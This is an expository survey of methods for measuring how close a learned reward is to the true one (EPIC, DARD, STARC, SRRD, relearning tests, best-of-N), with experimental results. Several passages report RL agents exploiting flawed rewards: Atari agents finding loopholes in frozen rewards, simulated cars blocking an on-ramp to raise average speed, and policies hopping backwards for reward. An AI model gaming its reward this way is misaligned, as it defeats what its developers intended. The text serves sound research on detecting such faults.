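### STARC: compare the ranking of all policies

Once the dynamics are fixed, rewards can differ in another way besides shaping and scale without changing behaviour. The robot's faulty wheel slips 20 per cent of the time, so rewards of 4 for entering A and 29 for slipping into B average 9, the same as the true rewards of 10 and 5. Moving reward between possible next states without changing the average for any state and action is called *S′-redistribution*. Skalse and Abate had proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive rescaling and S′-redistribution.

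Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, is a family of distances built on that result. Each member works in three steps.

1. Canonicalise: apply a linear function c that gives two rewards the same form exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Normalise: divide the result by a measure of its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Compare: measure the distance between the two normalised rewards, for instance as the length of the straight line between them.

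One suitable canonical form, which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling, is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the environment's dynamics supply S′, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. The formula tells how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow the fixed policy from the start. On the 3-by-3 grid, a reward consists of 405 numbers, one for each state, action and next state. After canonicalisation only 9 × 4 = 36 of them can vary independently.

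In the robot's corridor, the true rewards for the three rooms are 10, 5 and 0. A random choice is worth 5 on average, and subtracting that average gives canonical values of 5, 0 and −5. The learned reward that swaps B and C gives 10, 0 and 5, so its canonical values are 5, −5 and 0. After each list is divided by its Euclidean length, √50, the straight-line distance between them is 1, on a scale from 0 to 2. The table also gives the largest true return the robot could lose by switching from any policy to one that scores at least as high under the learned reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns.

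| Situation | True values of the choices | Learned values | STARC distance | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty wheel, 4 and 29 in place of 10 and 5 | 9, 5, 0 | 9, 5, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Same rewards, wheel repaired | 10, 5, 0 | 4, 5, 0 | 0.70 | 60% |
| B and C swapped, all rooms open | 10, 5, 0 | 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 75% |
| B and C swapped, A locked | 5, 0 (B, C) | 0, 5 (B, C) | 2 | 100% |

The 75 per cent arises because, under the swapped reward, a robot that visits A and B equally often scores no higher than one that always visits C. By the true values in the table, the first robot averages 7.5 out of a possible 10 and the second gets 0. A robot that fully maximises the swapped reward still goes to A and loses nothing.

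### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues use this kind of worst case to define what a good distance should do. Here J₁(π) is the expected return of policy π under the true reward, J₂(π) is its expected return under the learned reward, and range₁ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible J₁.

A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all pairs of rewards and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

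J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂).

A small distance then ensures that improving a policy according to the learned reward cannot cost much of the true return that was available.

A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for all pairs of rewards, some policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfy

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂).

The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if all policies do equally well under both. Completeness rules out false alarms, because a large distance means that a high-regret mistake exists. This is consistent with the finding that no distance gives a lower bound on regret in every environment, because the STARC distance is calculated for one environment at a time. In the building where the robot lands in a random room, the STARC distance is zero.

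Skalse and colleagues proved that all STARC distances are sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions. They also proved that any two distances with both properties lie within constant factors of each other. Skalse and Abate (2024) build on these results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to study how wrong assumptions about a demonstrator affect the learned reward.

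The proof has a geometric interpretation. Each policy can be represented by a list of how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. Multiplying each frequency by that transition's reward and adding up the results gives the policy's return, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. If two reward functions point in nearly the same direction, a change of policy that gains much on one can lose only a little on the other. As the angle between them grows, larger losses become possible. Every STARC distance is within constant factors of this angle.

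Skalse and colleagues describe their result as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards. That holds for their definition of regret, which they call fairly strong. It counts an error in how a reward compares two poor policies even if the error would never affect a fully trained policy, as with the swapped rooms while A is open. This strictness is useful, since training often stops before it reaches the best policy. Because of the constant factors, two STARC distances can also rank two learned rewards differently in practice by how close they are to the true one.

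### Why EPIC has a regret bound and is still not sound

EPIC's bound multiplies the distance by the numerical size of the true reward, while soundness uses the range of returns the agent can actually obtain. The appendices to *STARC* show that these two quantities can differ, and a version of the argument works with the faulty wheel. If the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one, the robot goes to C and loses everything it could have gained. We can then add to both rewards a penalty of 1,000,000 for entering A when aiming for A and a bonus of 4,000,000 for slipping into B. With the faulty wheel these average to zero, because 0.8 × 1,000,000 equals 0.2 × 4,000,000, so every policy earns the same expected return as before.

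EPIC's canonical forms do not remove S′-redistribution, so the shared millions dominate the canonical forms of both rewards. Their correlation is almost exactly 1 and the EPIC distance almost exactly 0, although the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. The regret bound still holds, because the true reward's numerical size is now in the millions and the bound allows losses much larger than a few points. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should not be compared with the reward's numerical size, since a developer wants to know how much of the attainable return the robot might lose.

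The near-zero distance makes more sense across a range of dynamics. Once a mechanic repairs the wheel, aiming for A loses about a million under both rewards, so the two rewards match on the choice with by far the largest consequences. EPIC is insensitive to their remaining differences because it allows for dynamics under which the large losses they share matter. This doesn't help a developer whose wheel will stay faulty.

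EPIC is not complete either. Suppose a robot in a building is rewarded only for pressing one particular doorbell. The true reward gives 1 if the robot then stays where it is and 0.1 if the door opens and takes it to the next room, while the learned reward swaps these values. If pressing the bell has only these two outcomes, both rewards give a positive average amount for pressing it, whatever the chance that the door opens, and nothing for any other action. They therefore rank all policies identically, yet the EPIC distance between them is positive. Skalse and colleagues' proof uses rewards of this form.

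### Which dynamics to use

A STARC distance requires the transition dynamics, which developers often do not know exactly. Skalse and colleagues reply that value-adjusted levelling needs only samples of next states, which are available wherever reinforcement learning is possible. They also say that anyone evaluating a reward for an environment other than the training environment can use the evaluation environment's dynamics.

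This answers the objection when the developer knows where the system will run. With the repaired wheel's dynamics, the calculation gives 0.70 instead of 0 and exposes the fault. But someone has to think of the repair and be able to simulate it, because the distance of zero for the faulty wheel doesn't indicate what the distance would be for any other wheel. DARD has the same limitation, and Wulfe and colleagues recommend it for physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change much.

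EPIC can detect a fault that would matter only under dynamics nobody has considered. But it relies on a network's scores for transitions the network was not trained on, and a bad score there may or may not matter. If a new lift lets the robot go straight from the dock to room C, the score for that jump becomes important, but EPIC averages it with scores for moves that remain impossible, such as passing through a wall. Skalse and colleagues mention variants of STARC that do not use the dynamics, but these lose the stronger guarantees and, like EPIC, are neither sound nor complete.

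Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC's value functions require a repeated calculation that can take about as much computing as learning a policy. Comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid that. Value-adjusted levelling keeps its policy fixed, so it doesn't depend on a search for a good policy, which might fail. In a large environment, however, it needs another neural network to estimate the values, and that network's errors affect the distance.

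### The need for a reference reward

All these distances compare two rewards, so they can show that a learned reward is right only if the reward it is compared with is right. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends them for evaluation on data sets that include the true rewards, which benchmarks often provide but other data sets rarely do.

Gleave and colleagues suggest paying once for a good stand-in. If a proxy reward, trained on a large amount of human data, lies within a distance ε of the true reward, the triangle inequality gives

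D(learned, true) ≤ D(learned, proxy) + ε.

A developer can then test many learned rewards against the proxy with little effort. The hard part is establishing ε, which requires queries to the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues propose a similar benchmark for driving or robotics. Experts would label a small set of demonstrations by hand, and the resulting reward would serve as the reference for rewards learned from a larger set.

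They also suggest comparing a retrained reward with an earlier version that has worked well in deployment. A large distance would be a reason to inspect the transitions on which the two disagree before releasing the new version. A small distance would show that little has changed, so the new version would likely still have any fault in the old one that has not yet caused trouble.

When no reference reward is available, Gleave and colleagues propose grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They expect the rewards in large groups to be more likely correct, because several methods have arrived at similar results. This argument is weaker when the data sets share a spurious feature. If every data set comes from cars whose dashboard light turns on during braking, all the methods may learn to reward the light, and the rewards in the largest group may share this fault.

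Even with a perfect reference reward, the distance may not show that the learned reward depends on the light. A distance estimated from samples depends heavily on the transitions in the coverage distribution. If the bulb works in all of them, a reward for the light can correlate almost perfectly with a reward for braking at the right time, so the tester has to include drives in which the two rewards differ. If the distance then rises to 0.3, the tester can't tell from that number alone whether the cause is the light, the treatment of pedestrians or small errors spread over every transition. To find the cause, the tester has to look at the individual scores or change one feature at a time.

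## Experiments that test the reward distances

A reward distance is useful if researchers can tell from it that a learned reward will produce a bad policy, before they train one. They have tested this mainly in simulations where they know the true reward, so they can train a policy on each learned reward and check whether the policy's return under the true reward is low when the distance is large.

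### Learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point mass must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by four methods, using training data generated from the true reward. Regression fits a network directly to the true reward of each transition, and preference comparison fits it to choices between pairs of short clips. The other two are versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from a policy's runs, while training the policy to make the two harder to distinguish. The reward depends only on the state in one version and on both the state and the action in the other. Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL five times and kept the run with the highest true return.

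They then estimated each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward on three coverage distributions from the original maze. The first came from random actions, the second from an expert policy, and the third from a mixture that switched between the random and expert policies with a probability of 5 per cent at each step. Finally, for each reward, they trained nine new policies in the original maze and nine in a test maze with the wall moved. A policy from the original maze runs into the wall in the test maze. Returns closer to zero are better.

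| Reward | Distance × 1,000, random runs | Distance × 1,000, expert runs | Distance × 1,000, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparison | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

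The four learned rewards ranked in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and the two with small distances produced good policies in both mazes. AIRL's state-only reward had an EPIC distance of 0.4 or more, a clear warning that someone watching only the policy trained alongside it would have missed. That policy scored −5.43 in the original maze, nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable on the transitions the first policy made but not on those a new policy makes while learning.

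The test maze adds less evidence than it seems to. Both rewards that failed there had also failed in the original maze, so the experiment doesn't include a reward that fails only after the wall moves. A distance would be most valuable in that case. The experiment also compares only four learned rewards, with a wide gap between the good pair and the bad pair. Returns are also an imperfect measure of reward quality, since policies trained on the preference reward did better in the test maze than policies trained on the true reward.

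EPIC has a clearer advantage in speed. In a simpler task, where the agent moves along a line, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons among five hand-written rewards in 17 seconds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals narrower than 0.023. Training policies on the five rewards would have taken about four hours. Correlating the returns of whole runs was even simpler to program, but it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. This happened because shaping lowers a run's return by the potential of its starting state, and the starting state varied in this task.

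### Mirage, a reward written to deceive

Gleave and colleagues also wrote a reward, Mirage, that they expected to defeat their own method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" spot, far from the agent's starting point and on the other side of the wall, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. Policies trained on Mirage go to the wrong place and score −30.4 in the original maze, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

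With random runs, Mirage's EPIC distance (times 1,000) was 17.0, about half that of the best learned reward. With expert runs it was 0.05, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Only the mixture of random and expert actions revealed the fault, with a distance of 397. Random runs rarely reach the spot, and the expert's route to the goal does not pass it. In the mixture, expert actions often take the agent around the wall, and random actions then take it away from the goal.

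The estimate from random runs had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.5 to 35.2, which is wide enough to suggest that a few rare transitions determine the result. The interval from the expert runs ended at 0.09, so it gave no such warning of a problem.

Four deliberately poor coverage distributions also failed to reveal the fault. For two of them, Gleave and colleagues drew states and next states independently, so most transitions were impossible. The third confined random runs to a small square without the goal, and the fourth used a policy that goes to the wrong corner. Under all four, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any learned reward was. In the small square, the regression reward, which trains good policies, had a distance of 0.705, compared with 0.558 for one of the failed AIRL rewards. EPIC's results in a robot-feeding task also reversed depending on the choice of data.

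Mirage is consistent with EPIC's regret bound. The best policy for Mirage goes to a spot that the expert never visits, and the bound does not apply when the coverage distribution leaves out such transitions. A tester could improve the coverage by training a policy on the learned reward and adding its runs to the sample, because training steers the policy toward states that the reward overrates. But this requires training a policy, which computing EPIC alone does not.

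### Scores for transitions that cannot happen

PointMaze was also an easy test for EPIC because its true reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. Wulfe and colleagues point out that networks fitted to it therefore tend to ignore the next state, so EPIC's impossible transitions do little harm. They chose two tasks in which such transitions matter more. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a series of goals while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm has to reach a target. They fitted rewards to a shaped version of the true reward and repeated the procedure five times. These are the average distances (times 1,000) on random runs, with the true returns of policies trained on each reward. Higher returns are better.

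| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward, random noise on impossible transitions | 642 | 0 | 12.2 | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Regression on shuffled transitions | 14.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
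| Preference comparison | 697 | 110 | 10.8 | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward trained better policies than the true reward did, even though its EPIC distance of 0.69 was close to the 0.71 expected for unrelated rewards. The distance was high because EPIC averages over transitions unlike those the network was trained on. When Wulfe and colleagues fitted the same kind of network to shuffled data, whose randomly paired states resemble the transitions in EPIC's averages, the distance fell to 0.014.

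In Reacher, the preference reward has a smaller EPIC distance than the regression reward (165 against 182), even though policies trained on the preference reward earned only 32.8, against 82.3 for the regression reward. DARD reverses the order, giving 63.5 for the preference reward and 49.7 for the regression reward. The difference between the EPIC distances is only about one and a half times its standard error, compared with nearly five times for DARD. The results are therefore better evidence that EPIC could not separate a good reward from a bad one than that it systematically ranks the bad one as better.

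DARD does not give a passing threshold that applies across tasks. In Bouncing Balls, a reward at a DARD distance of 0.110 produced a higher return than the true reward, while in Reacher, a reward at a distance of 0.064 produced a return 60 per cent lower. Wulfe and colleagues also compared DARD distances with returns for 128 randomly weighted rewards in Reacher. Small distances generally corresponded to high returns, but some rewards close to the true one produced poor policies because they were almost zero until the arm reached the target, which made them hard to learn from.

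Both tasks suited DARD. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues included squared distances between positions in successive states among the reward network's inputs because these distances become extreme when a ball teleports. In Reacher, they added a bonus for reaching the goal and lengthened the time steps so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards.

In PointMaze, where steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, a regression reward had an EPIC distance of 0.015 and a DARD distance of 0.195 on random runs. On expert runs, its DARD distance rose to 0.480, about as large as the EPIC distances of AIRL rewards that had failed completely. However, policies trained on this reward still scored −8.02, compared with −4.73 for the true reward. Making the time steps five times longer reduced the DARD distance on random runs to 0.016, as one would expect if most of the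 excess was network noise.

Wulfe and colleagues also tested DARD with a neural network in place of the exact dynamics, and most results changed very little. But on expert runs in Reacher, the preference reward's distance fell from 0.251 to 0.210. The network overestimated how far the arm would end up from the target, so DARD sampled fewer transitions at the edge of the goal region, where the rewards differed most.

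### Thousands of small environments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances, far more than the earlier experiments had. Most of these distances combined a canonical form, a way of normalising it and a final measure of difference. The researchers randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions, gave each environment several random rewards, and calculated the regret from following the best policy for one reward when another was the true one. The comparison covered 49,152 pairs of rewards.

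With the same normalisation and final measure, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with value-adjusted levelling. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line prediction would explain about 61 per cent of the variation in regret for EPIC and DARD, and about 73 per cent for STARC. Value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of normalisation and final measure that Skalse and colleagues tried with both.

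The supposedly minor steps of normalising and comparing also had large effects. Using sums of absolute values for both, instead of straight-line length, raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. One combination that used largest values for both reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. Two developers who both report an "EPIC-like" distance may therefore have measured very different things.

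The experiment tested the formulas under ideal conditions. The environments were small enough to calculate everything exactly, and the rewards were random numbers rather than neural networks with unreliable scores outside their training data. The experiment also measured regret only under the dynamics used to calculate the STARC and DARD distances, so EPIC's coverage of other dynamics did not count in its favor.

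STARC estimates can be far from the true distance under less ideal conditions. Skalse and colleagues used value-adjusted levelling to estimate distances for several hand-written rewards in Reacher, where states are continuous. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with an extra, lower-reward target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, where the correct value is 2. The order is as expected, but the estimates span less than half of the scale from 0 to 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which always adds to the estimate because the calculation sums absolute values. A developer could still use such estimates to rank several learned rewards. But she couldn't tell whether a single learned reward with an estimated distance of 0.9 was perfect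 or seriously wrong unless she also measured a shaped copy of the reference reward to see what estimate a true distance of zero produces.

### Working from a log

Nyanhongo and colleagues trace EPIC's errors on an incomplete log to the usual way of estimating it. The estimate adds up the rewards in the log but divides by the number of possible combinations of states, as if every missing reward were zero, so the potentials no longer cancel.

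Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages instead over states that follow one another in the log. For a transition from s to s′, let S₁ be the states that can follow s′ and S₂ the non-final states that can follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all logged transitions, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow S₁ and S₂. The canonical form is

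C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

The first three averages correspond to EPIC's but leave behind the potentials of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄, which the other four averages remove. Most of the averages use only pairs of states that follow one another, which a log is likely to contain. The last two also use pairs that don't follow one another, but they include all the pairs used in the two averages before them, so the log will probably contain some of their pairs.

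Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on how much shaping remains when entries are missing. SRRD's limit is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's if the log contains nearly all the transitions between states that follow one another. These limits are relative to the largest value the canonical form could take, which grows with the number of terms. SRRD has eight terms and EPIC has four, so the same amount of remaining shaping is a smaller fraction of that value in SRRD.

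The first experiment used grids of 20 by 20 squares and compared logs of a reward with logs of its shaped copy, for which the correct distance is zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer logged transitions than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the logs covered less than 10 per cent of conceivable transitions, and EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no correction for shaping. The experiment tests only whether a formula wrongly gives a nonzero distance between equivalent rewards, so a formula that always gave zero would have scored best.

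A second experiment tested whether the distances could also detect differences between rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues computed rewards from the behaviour of several agents, then identified the agent behind each new reward from the known rewards closest to it. They did this with four kinds of reward in each of seven settings, including the video game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. In StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for EPIC and 69.5 per cent for DARD. Its advantage was usually smaller for rewards learned from demonstrations, possibly because they differed in ways other than potential shaping, and SRRD doesn't remove those differences.

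Recognising whose behaviour a reward came from does not show whether the reward matches what a user intended. Neither experiment measured the regret of policies trained on the rewards. SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC as the samples grow. No calculation on a log can reveal a fault like Mirage if the log contains no visit to the overrated spot.

### Few applications to language models

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) both list these distances among the ways to evaluate a learned reward. But few published studies appear to have computed them for reward models that score text, and Nyanhongo and colleagues leave rewards for language models to future work.

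Removing the effect of shaping is simple when the prompt is the starting state and a complete answer is a single action that ends the run. Shaping can then only add the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt, so the tester can subtract each prompt's average score and correlate the remaining scores with those of a trusted reward. It is harder to find a trusted reward for open-ended text and a sample of answers that includes the ones the reward model overrates.

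The closest applications in 2026 concern robots and simulated control tasks. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, used a model that scores a camera image by its similarity to a written goal. They adjusted the model to fit known features of each task, such as that a pole leaning left is as far from upright as one leaning equally far right. The adjustment did not use the true reward, but they had first trained the model on that reward to a moderate level. The EPIC distance from the true reward fell in all four tasks, from 0.431 to 0.278 in pole balancing but only from 0.344 to 0.313 in a reaching task with a robot arm. Policies also learned faster with the adjusted rewards. EPIC is more reliable here than in Bouncing Balls, because the model scores one image at a time and so never scores an impossible jump between two images.

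*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies language models that write rewards as program code and revise them based on how the trained policies behave. Extra revisions brought diminishing returns, probably because later ones mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this.

The same paper found faults in some of the benchmarks' reference rewards, the natural standard for measuring a distance. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 learned policies received more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place received comparable amounts. A learned reward at zero distance from such a reference would also reward hopping backwards.

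## Retraining a new policy from scratch

Retraining tests a learned reward without a second reward to compare it with. The tester freezes the learned reward, so that no further human judgements can correct it, and trains a new policy on it from random initial weights. The tester then scores the new policy's runs with the true reward or, if that isn't available, has people judge them. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call the policy that trained alongside the reward the *sampler*, because its runs supply the clips for comparison, and the new policy the *relearner*. Before this paper, researchers had mostly reported only how well the sampler did.

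### Why the sampler can succeed where the relearner fails

Suppose the delivery robot's building also has a cupboard off the corridor. The true reward for entering it is 0, but the network happens to give it 12. Early in training the sampler found room A, which people liked, and it has gone there ever since. No clip shows the cupboard, so no comparison has lowered its score. A relearner starts by moving at random, soon enters the cupboard and learns to go there, which gives it a learned return of 10.8 instead of 9 but a true return of 0.

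If the sampler had wandered into the cupboard, people would have preferred the clips of room A, and the next update would have lowered the cupboard's score. A reward that people keep correcting has to be right only in the places the sampler is currently visiting. This may be why one of the AIRL rewards in PointMaze had a good sampler, but every policy later trained on that reward failed.

A developer who only wants the sampler can keep it and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that such a method has learned a policy, not a reward. The difference matters when someone wants to reuse the reward with a larger network, a better training algorithm or a new environment.

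### Frozen rewards in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early version of the test on nine video games, with the on-screen score blacked out. They learned each reward from an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program that had access to the game's score made the comparisons, so human error could not explain a bad result. They then froze the reward from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it.

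Agents trained on a frozen reward did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward was still being updated, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the agents had found loopholes, and their predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. During joint training, an annotator can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common in the agent's play, and Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards. This is a good argument for continuing to collect judgements during training, but it also means that a sampler's success depends as much on the continuing corrections as on the final reward.

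Comparing learned and true reward on the original policy's play would probably not have revealed the problem. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the two against each other over stretches of play by the finished policies. In most games, including Montezuma's Revenge, rewards learned from simulated comparisons matched the true reward reasonably well.

### Better samplers and worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make relearning fail. They mainly tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. They collected 2,000 simulated comparisons in 50 rounds and varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds. The sampler trained for roughly 20,000 steps per round when the total was 1 million steps, and roughly 160,000 per round at the largest total, 8 million. For each total, they learned ten rewards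 and trained five relearners on each reward.

With a larger budget, the sampler performed better, but new policies trained from scratch on the learned reward performed worse. Choosing the budget by the sampler's performance would therefore have selected the worst reward.

The likely reason is the mix of clips. When training lasted 8 million steps, most clips showed the robot already running well, so most comparisons were between two good performances. With 1 million steps, the clips covered poor, middling and good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the longer training made the reward overfit to good running and left it a poor guide for a policy starting from scratch. A direct test of this hypothesis would be to add clips of poor running to the 8-million-step data and retrain. If the hypothesis is right, the reward may still score excellent running highest, and the relearners failed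 because they never learned to run that well. True returns alone don't show whether they failed for this reason or because they found a loophole in the reward.

A second experiment, in a 20-by-20 grid called "stay inside", rules out failed training as the cause of low returns. A wall with a narrow gap separates an inner room from an outer one, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. McKinney and colleagues calculated each relearner's near-optimal policy directly from the frozen reward instead of training it. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so few comparisons covered the outer room, and some networks scored cells there higher than any cell inside.

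Averaging five reward networks, each fitted to a different resample of the comparisons, removed the failures, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so their returns did not show the improvement.

Averaging works here because the networks' errors in unvisited cells differ. If each network's error has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ, the error of the average of five has standard deviation

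σ√((1 + 4ρ)/5).

Averaging the five networks shrinks their errors to 45 per cent of σ if the errors are independent, but only to 96 per cent if they have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging therefore does little to reduce the error from a spurious feature, such as the dashboard light, that all five networks have learned from the same data.

McKinney and colleagues also compared relearning with EPIC in a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner. After 400,000 steps of sampler training, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to grow, but the relearners did not get noticeably worse. The results differ because EPIC counts errors on all the transitions in its coverage distribution, whereas a relearner in such a simple grid does well as long as the learned reward still leads it to the right corner. The extra errors might still matter in a grid with a different layout.

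All these environments are simple, and the true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a weighted sum of the network's inputs. McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging several networks and training the sampler less, which helped here, may not help at larger scale.

### Repaired rewards and longer training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used retraining to check rewards that were partly written by hand. The method starts from a flawed formula and learns a correction for each transition from comparisons between runs of a policy trained on the current reward and runs of a reference policy. In a traffic simulation, the original formula rewarded average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block an on-ramp so that nobody could merge. In a diabetes simulation, the original formula gave more weight to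 the cost of treatment than to the patient's health.

After the repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies from random weights, using three random seeds (starting points for the random choices made in training). The new policies came close to the best achievable true return in the traffic and diabetes tasks and in a third task, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. They then continued training well past the length used during the repair. The traffic and pandemic policies held steady or improved, but the diabetes policy eventually got worse.

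The diabetes reward would have passed a retraining test of fixed length. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training later policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is reasonable if the algorithm stays the same, but a more efficient algorithm could reach the harmful behaviour in fewer steps. A tester who wants to know how much optimisation a reward can withstand has to train beyond the planned length and watch for when true performance falls.

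### Reward-model accuracy and the trained language model

Developers of language models rarely start from random weights. They take a copy of a model that can already follow instructions and train it on a reward model, often one frozen beforehand. Such a run is a kind of relearning test, but it is expensive, so developers would like to predict its outcome from the reward model's accuracy on ranked pairs of answers. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the benchmark RewardBench correlated with worse language models after training.

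Razin and colleagues' experiment with a perfectly accurate but compressed reward suggests one reason. They measured how much the true reward rose after one pass through the prompts and correlated this gain with properties of the six reward models they used.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Variance of its scores on the language model's own answers | 0.83 |
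| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from an existing data set | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures do not mean that accuracy is harmful. With only six reward models, the compressed one, built to be accurate and slow, has a large influence, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship changes with the set of reward models. The effect of variance has firmer support, because they also proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

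variance^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

Reward variance depends on which answers the language model tends to write, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every language model. Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest true gain differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance every time. Training on it also raised its own score the most, but the true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

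### Best-of-N sampling as a cheap substitute

Best-of-N sampling tests a reward model without training a policy. A language model writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the tester checks how good the highest-scoring answer is. The tester can generate the answers once and reuse them for every reward model.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared this test with full training. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They tested 113 reward models by best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The average result correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score.

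They also trained a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on the nine tests. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
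| Nine decent ones from the Tulu family, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor ones from the same family | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

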